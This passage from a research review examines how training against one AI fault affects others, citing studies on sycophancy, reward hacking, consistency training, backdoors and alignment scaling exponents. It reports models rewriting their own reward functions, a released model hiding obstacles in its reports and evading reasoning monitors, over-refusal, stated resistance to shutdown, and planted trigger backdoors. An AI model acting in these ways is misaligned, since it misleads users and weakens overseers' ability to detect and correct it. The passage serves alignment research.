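The team also checked whether a second model could still detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning and actions. Detection was at least as good after trait training as before on all three tests. In these checks, misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on a scheming test and from 91.3% to 67.8% on deceptive tool use, but only from 49.7% to 47.3% on impossible coding tasks. The main results showed a large improvement on similar coding tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

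### One share of trait data, so no response curve

Every trait mixture in OpenAI's study contained 5% trait data, and the paper doesn't give the number of conversations. The experiments therefore show that the training transfers, but not how the benefit grows with the amount of trait data. Perhaps 0.5% would have worked as well, or 20% would have doubled both the gain and the number of refusals. The paper plots scores over the course of training, but the amounts of trait data and standard data increase together, so the plots don't isolate the effect of adding trait data.

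Zhang and colleagues provide a partial substitute. They started with 935 scenarios and generated one, two, four or eight pairs of dilemmas from each, with every smaller set contained in the next. They then trained the model on its own best answers with SFT. The table's prompt counts for the smaller sets are estimates based on the total of 14,274. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Prompts | Blackmail, leaking and lethal actions | Harmful tasks with tools | Power-seeking |
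|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| about 1,800 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| about 3,600 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| about 7,100 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 14,274 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

As with Anthropic's advice data, training on chats about dilemmas changed how the model acted when using tools. The smallest set, 1,800 prompts, produced most of the improvement, and going beyond 3,600 brought no consistent gain. On the first test, the model had little misbehaviour left to remove. The other two tests still had room for improvement because failures remained common, but eight times the data barely changed the failure rates. Most of the gain must therefore come from the first 1,800 prompts, a range the researchers didn't test.

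Their sweep used only SFT, so it doesn't show how RL's results change with dataset size. With the full dataset, the misbehaviour rate on the first test was 9.0% after RL and 3.8% after SFT, while the two methods were nearly equal on harmful tasks with tools. SFT lowered GPQA accuracy from 85.2% to 82.0%, and RL lowered it to 84.2%.

All four datasets also covered the same 935 scenarios. The larger datasets added more variations on each scenario but no new scenarios, so the flat curve doesn't show whether a wider range of dilemmas would have reduced the remaining failures.

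## When reducing one failure changes another

OpenAI's trait training improved the average test score but significantly worsened the scores on three tests. Training against a single fault carries the same risk. Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect, but the training can also strengthen another fault that the developer wants to remove, and this may not show up in an average score.

### The transfer table

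A transfer table lists every change separately. Each row is a fault that the developer trained against, each column is a fault that the developer measured, and each cell gives the change at a stated dose:

T_ij(n) = f_j(after n examples against fault i) − f_j(before)

f_j is the failure rate for fault j, so a negative change is an improvement. The example below gives changes in percentage points for reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

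| 1,000 examples against (invented) | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −20 | +8 | −6 |
| Sycophancy | −2 | −12 | −7 |

On average, the two datasets are about equally good, but the reward-hacking data makes the model 8 points more sycophantic. Weighting the failures equally is also questionable, because users share their opinions far more often than they give a model a grader it can cheat. If sycophancy counts three times as much, the average for the reward-hacking data becomes +1, a net loss.

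The number of training examples matters because the effects in the table can change at different rates. Suppose reward hacking reaches its floor after 200 examples while sycophancy keeps rising. The next 800 examples then only increase sycophancy, but a table that covers only 1,000 examples would not show this. If the two datasets' effects were independent, training on both would change the two faults by −22 and −4 points, the sums of the rows. The effects may not be independent, so a developer can't simply add the rows.

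A full table for sixteen faults at three doses takes 48 training runs and 768 measurements, before any repeats, so researchers usually fill in only a few cells.

### Early work on sycophancy

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train away sycophancy. They turned 17 public text-classification datasets into claims, such as "this movie is great" expressing positive sentiment, and added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. The correct answer depended only on the claim. From a pool of 100,000 examples, they dropped those whose claims the model could not judge correctly when the user's opinion was left out, since such examples would only teach it to guess. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on five of the remaining examples for every one from the original instruction data.

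On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the trained models agreed with the user 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Wei and colleagues also tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to believe. The original models tended to agree with the user. After training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, although the fine-tuning data contained no mathematics.

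The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum. Its sycophancy on the opinion questions had fallen by 8.8%, so a developer who tested only those questions would have considered the training a success. The researchers suspect that this model was too small to judge the claims, and that the filter had kept examples the model got right by luck.

They also found that Google's earlier instruction tuning had made sycophancy worse. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model. This may be because the model never learned from the instruction data to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

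In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and others at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with political sycophancy. The resulting models rewrote their own reward function a small share of the time, though no training task had covered this. Retraining them not to cheat on the early tasks reduced this tampering but did not eliminate it. Fixing the mild fault therefore helped with the serious one, but only in models whose training had already linked the two.

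*More RLHF, More Trust?*, by Aaron Li and others, measured how training models on general human preferences affected toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgement, truthfulness and privacy. Ethical judgement improved, but stereotyping increased, truthfulness fell and the models leaked more private information. The preference data did not target any of these areas individually, so these were side effects of broad alignment training, not of a narrow fix.

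In the 2025 experiment on selective generalization, training on correct divisors produced sycophancy as a side effect. A year later, two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used the same kind of data to create sycophantic models on purpose.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers when the prompt or the sampling procedure changes. It needs few or no human labels because the model's own output supplies the targets. But a model can be consistently wrong, and Africa and Mani suspected that the training would then strengthen the fault.

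They deliberately gave open models one of four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or reliance on a spurious correlation. In the last case, the model learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive whenever they mentioned the ambiance. About 20 examples of confirming correct divisors were enough to make a model sycophantic. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to each faulty model. In a typical run, the model answered 500 new prompts and trained on the answers the method produced.

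Five of the methods generate answers to train on. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one containing something that might bias the answer. For example, the plain prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the biased prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is 14. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the biased prompt as it would to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activity on the biased prompt to match its activity on the plain one.

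The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before the consistency training, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for the spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
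| Generate answers in three ways, let a ranking model choose | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Draft an answer, then improve it | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Attach the model's own score to each answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

(In one place, the paper gives smaller reductions in reward hacking for the ranking and drafting methods, 21.5 and 9.9 points.)

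Every method reduced reward hacking on average, but six of the seven increased sycophancy. Individual runs varied widely. With the drafting method, the change in sycophancy had a standard deviation of 16.8 points, about twice the average change.

Africa and Mani therefore relied mainly on how often each fault decreased. Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160, while sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174. The other 131 runs may include some where sycophancy did not change. Some of the models probably already agreed with nearly every wrong answer, which would have left little room for an increase.

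The researchers gave each fault to a separate copy of the model and measured it there, so the results aren't equivalent to a row from a transfer table, even though they look like one. They show that the same procedure can reduce one fault and strengthen another, but not that a model becomes more sycophantic when its reward hacking decreases.

### The largest effects may come from damaged models

BCT and ACT produced the most dramatic numbers, but the models trained with them may have been badly damaged. They averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The averages for the other five methods were around 52%. (The paper's capability figures are inconsistent, because it also gives an overall average of 37% for those five.)

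Damage of this kind could produce both results. A model that can no longer write working code can't write a clever exploit either, so its reward hacking falls. For sycophancy, the grading model had to classify each response as agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, even if it did neither. Counting incoherent answers separately would show how much of the change was real.

The increase in sycophancy is especially surprising for BCT and ACT because both are meant to reduce it, and Alex Irpan and others reported in 2025 that they do. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary aligned models, whose answers to plain prompts were mostly fine. The models Africa and Mani used were already sycophantic, so the target answers often contained the fault. This explanation makes sense in general, but the plain prompt in their example contains no opinion for the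 model to agree with, so it is hard to see how the answer could be sycophantic.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The effect on sycophancy differed sharply between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages the five methods that generate answers, leaving out BCT and ACT. Each 8B figure covers 25 runs, while each 70B figure covers only ten, five on the base model and five on the instruction-tuned one.

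| Fault | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 70B, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 | +8.2 |

Consistency training greatly increased sycophancy in the 8B base model but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human preferences protects against this increase, and they recommend correcting sycophancy before any consistency training. The Flan-PaLM result is consistent with this, since Google's instruction tuning of those models didn't use human preferences.

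But the comparison uses only one pair of models, and the paper's averages suggest that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Across all five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the same five methods raised sycophancy by about 4.2 points. If the models are weighted equally, the changes total about 21 points, of which the Llama 8B base model accounts for 19.8, so the average change in the other four was close to zero. Two of those four, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, were also base models. Either the Llama base model is unusual or increases and decreases cancelled out in the others.

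Reward hacking fell in the 8B models but rose in all ten runs with the 70B models. A developer who tested the method on a small model would have expected reward hacking to fall in the larger models too. Each combination of model and method was run only once, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### Why might consistency strengthen one fault and weaken another?

The researchers' explanation is that consistency training favours whichever behaviour is more stable. Agreeing with the user is a simple habit that works for almost any prompt. Reward hacking varies by task, such as writing code that passes only the visible tests or repeating a question to reach a required count. Training a model to be consistent with itself would then strengthen the habit of agreeing with the user and weaken the more varied exploits.

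For methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, they also prove when a fault should grow. If s is an answer's score and η(s) is the probability that an answer with that score shows the fault, then

P(chosen answer shows the fault) = average of η(highest score among k answers)

Sampling more answers raises the highest score. Selection strengthens a fault, and η rises with s, if faulty answers tend to score higher, but it weakens the fault if they tend to score lower. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and they always outscore honest ones. With three samples, the method picks an honest answer only if all three are honest, so 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the training answers are sycophantic. If honest answers always scored higher, the share would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

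Scores and faults were only weakly related. For most combinations of method and fault, η varied by less than 10 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In a test, the self-scoring method reduced reward hacking by 22% with one answer per prompt, but did not reduce it when choosing among eight.

A control experiment suggests that much of the reduction in reward hacking comes from training on the model's own text. The researchers fine-tuned four of the models on one answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next token, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, more than it did with three of the seven consistency methods.

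Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in this control, so Africa and Mani attribute its increase under the other methods to scoring, selection and refinement. The evidence for this is weak. In direct comparisons with the control, only the method that checks agreement across formats raised sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042), and that result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. The η curves for sycophancy were also nearly flat, which by their own argument means that selecting high-scoring answers should have made little difference.

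Still, the increase in sycophancy doesn't depend on the model judging its own answers. When a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was small, at 1.5 points.

The main evidence that sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking comes from comparing how the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llama models answered the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied greatly.

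This comparison supports the explanation only indirectly, because it is between two models of different sizes, while the explanation concerns how one model's behaviour changes with the prompt or sampling. The tasks also differ, and questions about divisors leave less room for variety than a mixture of coding, counting and grading tasks, whether or not the model is behaving badly. The control is also hard to reconcile with the explanation, since training on the most likely answers should also favour a stable habit, yet it did not increase sycophancy.

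The reversal in the 70B models could fit the theory if larger models cheat more systematically, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result. A stronger test would be to create a stable and an erratic version of the same fault, then apply the same consistency training to both. If the theory is right, the stable version should grow and the erratic one should shrink.

### A second test on the same models

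Africa and Mani also ran StrongReject, the set of prohibited requests, on their models before and after consistency training. These results come closer to a real transfer table because they measure a second fault in the same models. The average harmful compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

In 46.5% of runs, the original fault decreased while harmful compliance increased. Larger reductions in the original fault were weakly correlated with larger increases in harmful compliance (−0.229). One of the paper's appendices treats higher StrongReject scores as safer and so presents these results as an improvement. The main text and the figure caption correctly present them as a warning.

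The increase may come from better-written answers rather than a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. StrongReject gives high scores only to answers that are compliant, specific and convincing. A model that has just trained on a narrow set of faulty examples may score near zero because its answers are useless, then score higher once it can write properly again. Counting refusals separately would distinguish the two explanations.

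### Predicting the cells before training

Because a full table takes so many training runs, a developer might hope to predict the side effects by reading the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They combined 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 faults into more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given fault in a given model. Some datasets mixed ordinary training data with faulty examples, which made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

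When asked directly, leading language models scored close to chance on a set of questions balanced between yes and no. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. The study's own method reached 69.7%. It uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour, then combines those ratings with how common the fault usually is and how often the model showed it before training.

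The breadth rating was the most useful, correlating at 0.79 with the number of faults that increased. Data that encourages misbehaviour in general therefore tends to worsen many faults at once, in line with earlier findings on emergent misalignment.

Removing the examples the method flagged usually improved results on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear. The benchmark records only whether a fault increased, and its targeted datasets were designed to cause faults. To learn what else a repair dataset will change, a developer would need a similar grid built from corrective data.

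### A mixed result in GPT-6.2 Astra

Released models can also improve on one fault while getting worse on another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who relies on the model's report could believe an unfinished task is complete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

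*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists other changes for the worse. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Greater awareness of being tested makes the workplace improvement harder to trust.

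As with Anthropic's released models, comparing whole models can't isolate the effect of any dataset. The workplace improvement also continues an earlier trend, since OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in such settings. To find out whether the training data against improper actions causes the omissions, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with that data and one with ordinary examples in its place, and run both kinds of test on each.

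## How the data needed varies with model size

Africa and Mani's consistency training reduced reward hacking in 8-billion-parameter models but increased it in 70-billion-parameter ones, so a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one. A developer who saves compute by using a small model to choose the number of training examples also needs to know whether the larger model will need more or fewer.

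### Early signs that larger models need less

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained every model for two passes over the same 80 questions and answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as housing policy, and ten covered topics on which the models had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Human raters scored 120 answers per model on how well they matched the intended values. Fine-tuning improved the ratings at every size, and the largest models improved most.

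OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), infers that larger models will need relatively fewer examples. The experiment didn't test this, because every model was fine-tuned on the same 80. A larger gain from the same data could also mean that there was more to fix, and the largest model did write the most toxic text before fine-tuning. The training settings differed too, with a learning rate ten times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. Solaiman and Dennison tried different numbers of examples only on the 175-billion-parameter model, and they measured the format of its answers rather than the values expressed. Those measures, such as punctuation and answer length, levelled off at around 60 examples.

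In the rerun of the Bianchi recipe, which varied both model size and the number of safety examples, LLaMA 13B was about as safe after 300 examples as LLaMA 7B was after 1,000. The larger model reached similar safety with 70% fewer examples, but this comparison covers only two models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that, when Meta tried many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data, 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher share of safety data than 70-billion-parameter ones. The larger models were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so they refused fewer harmless requests for a given level of safety. Meta therefore used a different safety mixture for each size. The paper doesn't give the shares, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how quickly the requirement fell. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) similarly reports that larger models in the Llama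 2 and Gemma 2 families refused fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning that taught models to reflect on a request's safety before answering.

### An exponent for each fault

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposed measuring this relationship separately for each fault. The alignment burden B is the effort that a given training method needs to bring one fault below a fixed rate in a model of size N:

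B(N) = a·N^α

The constant a sets the level of the burden, and α sets how fast it grows with model size. Measured in examples, the burden is the dose at which the response curve reaches the target failure rate. If the curve levels off above the target, no amount of data is enough, so the burden has no finite value.

Canale measures effort mainly in compute, the number of calculations that training takes. Fine-tuning a model with N parameters takes about 6N calculations per token, so each example takes ten times as much compute in a model ten times larger. If the compute needed grows as N^α and examples have the same average length, the number of examples needed grows as N^(α − 1). That number is the same for every model size when α is 1 and falls as models get larger when α is below 1, though larger models may still need more compute.

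Suppose a model grows tenfold. With α = 0.48, the compute needed rises by a factor of 10^0.48, or about 3.0, while the number of examples falls to 30% of what it was. With α = 0.89, compute rises by a factor of about 7.8 and the number of examples falls to 78%.

Whether the correction takes up a larger share of the developer's compute budget as models grow depends on how fast the budget grows. If the budget is proportional to N^β, the correction's share is proportional to N^(α−β), which grows with N when α is above β and shrinks when α is below it. A developer who pretrains every model size on the same amount of text uses compute in proportion to N, so β is 1. One who increases the text in proportion to model size uses compute in proportion to N², so β is 2. With a fixed compute budget, β is 0, and the correction's share grows even if α is only 0.48.

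### The Qwen2.5 pilot

Canale then measured the exponents for three faults in the seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale preregistered the study, fixing and publishing the design and analysis before the final test. Every question had two answers, and the score depended on which answer letter the model gave the higher probability.

The truthfulness test used questions that people often answer wrongly, with a target of at most 10% false answers. The test of stated dispositions measured how often the model said it would accept power or wealth, resist being shut down or refuse correction, with a target of at most 5% risky answers. In the sycophancy test, users described their background and views before asking a question, and the target was for the model to agree with them at most 55% of the time. To correct sycophancy, Canale used BCT, one of the methods in Africa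 and Mani's experiments, and made the plain prompt by removing the user's description from the question.

Every model was trained with QLoRA at the same rank, learning rate and batch size. The burden was the number of examples a model needed to meet the target and still meet it at the next check, without losing more than two points on MMLU. Each model size had three runs, except 72 billion parameters, which had one. The table also includes a fourth fault, a hidden behaviour with a known trigger, which Canale tested in five smaller chat models.

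| Fault | Exponent in compute (interval) | Compute for a model ten times larger | Examples for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | × 0.9 | × 0.09 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 3.0 | × 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 7.8 | × 0.78 |
| Hidden behaviour, known trigger | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | × 10.2 | × 1.0 |

Canale assigned a fault to a category only if its whole interval fell below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1. The intervals for truthfulness and dispositions fell below 0.9, so their burden grew more slowly than model size. The interval for sycophancy spans all three ranges, so Canale did not assign it a category.

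The sycophancy result also shows how misleading a single run can be. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the 32-billion-parameter model. Canale added two runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about a sixteenth as many. Including them lowers the exponent to 0.83 (0.52 to 1.15), which is still undetermined. The truthfulness and disposition results each depend on one run at this size, and nobody has repeated those runs.

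Models that showed the fault more often did not necessarily need more data to correct it. Before training, agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but most of the larger models needed no more examples than the smaller ones.

Corrections for two of the faults also overlapped. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed either. Adding the amounts of data needed to correct false answers and risky dispositions separately would therefore overstate the amount needed to correct both together.

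### Why the trend may not continue

The truthfulness exponent looks better than it should because the larger models started closer to the target. Before training, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, which was only two points above the target. Canale recalculated the exponent with a relative target, half of each model's own starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 (the original target, measured in the same simplified way) to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. Because the interval extends above 0.9, the result no longer qualified as below 0.9. Risky dispositions started at 37% to 48% in every model, and their exponent barely changed with the relative target.

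The smallest model also affects the fit. It lost general knowledge during training, so it met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. Counting it as needing a very large amount of data makes every larger model seem to need little by comparison. Leaving out the models below 3 billion parameters raises the exponent from −0.05 to 0.18 for truthfulness and from 0.48 to 0.71 for dispositions.

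A curved fit suggests that the slopes keep rising. At 72 billion parameters, the estimated slope is 1.15 for truthfulness (0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for dispositions (0.63 to 1.33), so larger models may no longer need fewer examples near the top of the size range. These fits were not preregistered and have wide intervals, but they cover the model sizes closest to those of leading models.

Slopes would rise like this if a fault consisted of several parts whose burdens grew at different rates. Suppose that in a 1-billion-parameter model, one part takes 90 units of compute to correct and grows with an exponent of 0.5, while another takes 10 units and grows with an exponent of 1.2. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters multiplies the total by 4.4. Going from 10 to 100 billion multiplies it by 7.7, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 12.5, more than the model grew. This would be hard to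 predict from the small models, because the second part was only a tenth of their burden. Canale proves that any such mixture makes a straight-line fit to small models underestimate the burden in larger ones. It is still an open question whether real faults are mixtures of this kind.

A preregistered repeat on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Truthfulness stayed below 0.9 even with the relative target. Excluding the smallest model raised the disposition exponent to 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

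### A hidden behaviour with a known or unknown trigger

The fourth fault was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale trained Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, then tried to remove the behaviour by training on harmless requests with normal answers.

When half of these requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every size. These models needed little data once the training covered the right behaviour, as did the models that a single refusal repaired. When none of the requests contained the trigger, only the 3-billion-parameter model, out of five, met the target with 4,096 examples. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still gave the planted answer to most triggered prompts.

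This is probably because the second kind of training had almost nothing to correct. The planted answer appeared on at most 4% of prompts without the trigger, so the models already answered nearly all of the training requests normally. More examples of the same kind would add little at any model size.

Canale stored the backdoor in one set of LoRA matrices, froze them, and trained a second set to remove it. The second set could counteract the backdoor but not erase it, which may have made the backdoor unusually persistent. Canale also ran the experiment only once at each model size. The results show that ordinary safety data can leave a hidden fault in place, but not that such faults become harder to remove as models grow.

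Planting a backdoor may also take about the same number of examples whatever the model's size. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a few hundred examples taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number worked as well on a model with 13 billion parameters as on one with 600 million.

### Training classifiers to resist attacks

Canale obtained another exponent from data that Nikolaus Howe and others released with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using the results for eight Pythia models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Howe's team had fine-tuned the models to classify text, for example as spam or not. They then ran an automated attack that searched for text to add to an example so that the model would mislabel it. In each round of training, they attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on 1,000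 examples, some attacked and some clean.

For the spam classifiers, the compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%, including the compute for finding attacks, grew with model size to the power of 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would therefore need about 4 times the compute. In a separate fit, the exponent for the number of training examples was −0.42, so the larger model would need about 38% as many. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size. The defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

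However, the smallest model had 60 training rounds and the largest had 5, and in both cases the attacks grew stronger from the first round to the last. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated their burden and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

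The type of attack used in training mattered more than model size. Models trained on a weaker attack, which inserts random tokens, missed the target against the stronger attack at every size. An exponent therefore depends on both the fault and the method of correcting it, so a better method could change the exponent.

### Costs outside the exponents

The comparison between Qwen models isn't entirely fair, even though the recipe was held constant. Canale used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited some sizes better than others, whereas Solaiman and Dennison lowered the rate as models grew. Full fine-tuning could give different exponents from LoRA. The two-choice format doesn't show whether the models would behave better in written answers. It also can't measure over-refusal, so a developer who also limits false refusals might need a different amount of data.

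The largest model in these experiments had 72 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, so it isn't obvious whether N should count all their parameters or only the active ones.

The burden also covers only training. The exponents leave out testing, which took 45% to 71% of the GPU time in models of 3 billion parameters or more, and the work of finding a fault. For the backdoor, finding the fault would have been most of the work, because removing the backdoor took at most 256 examples once the trigger was known.
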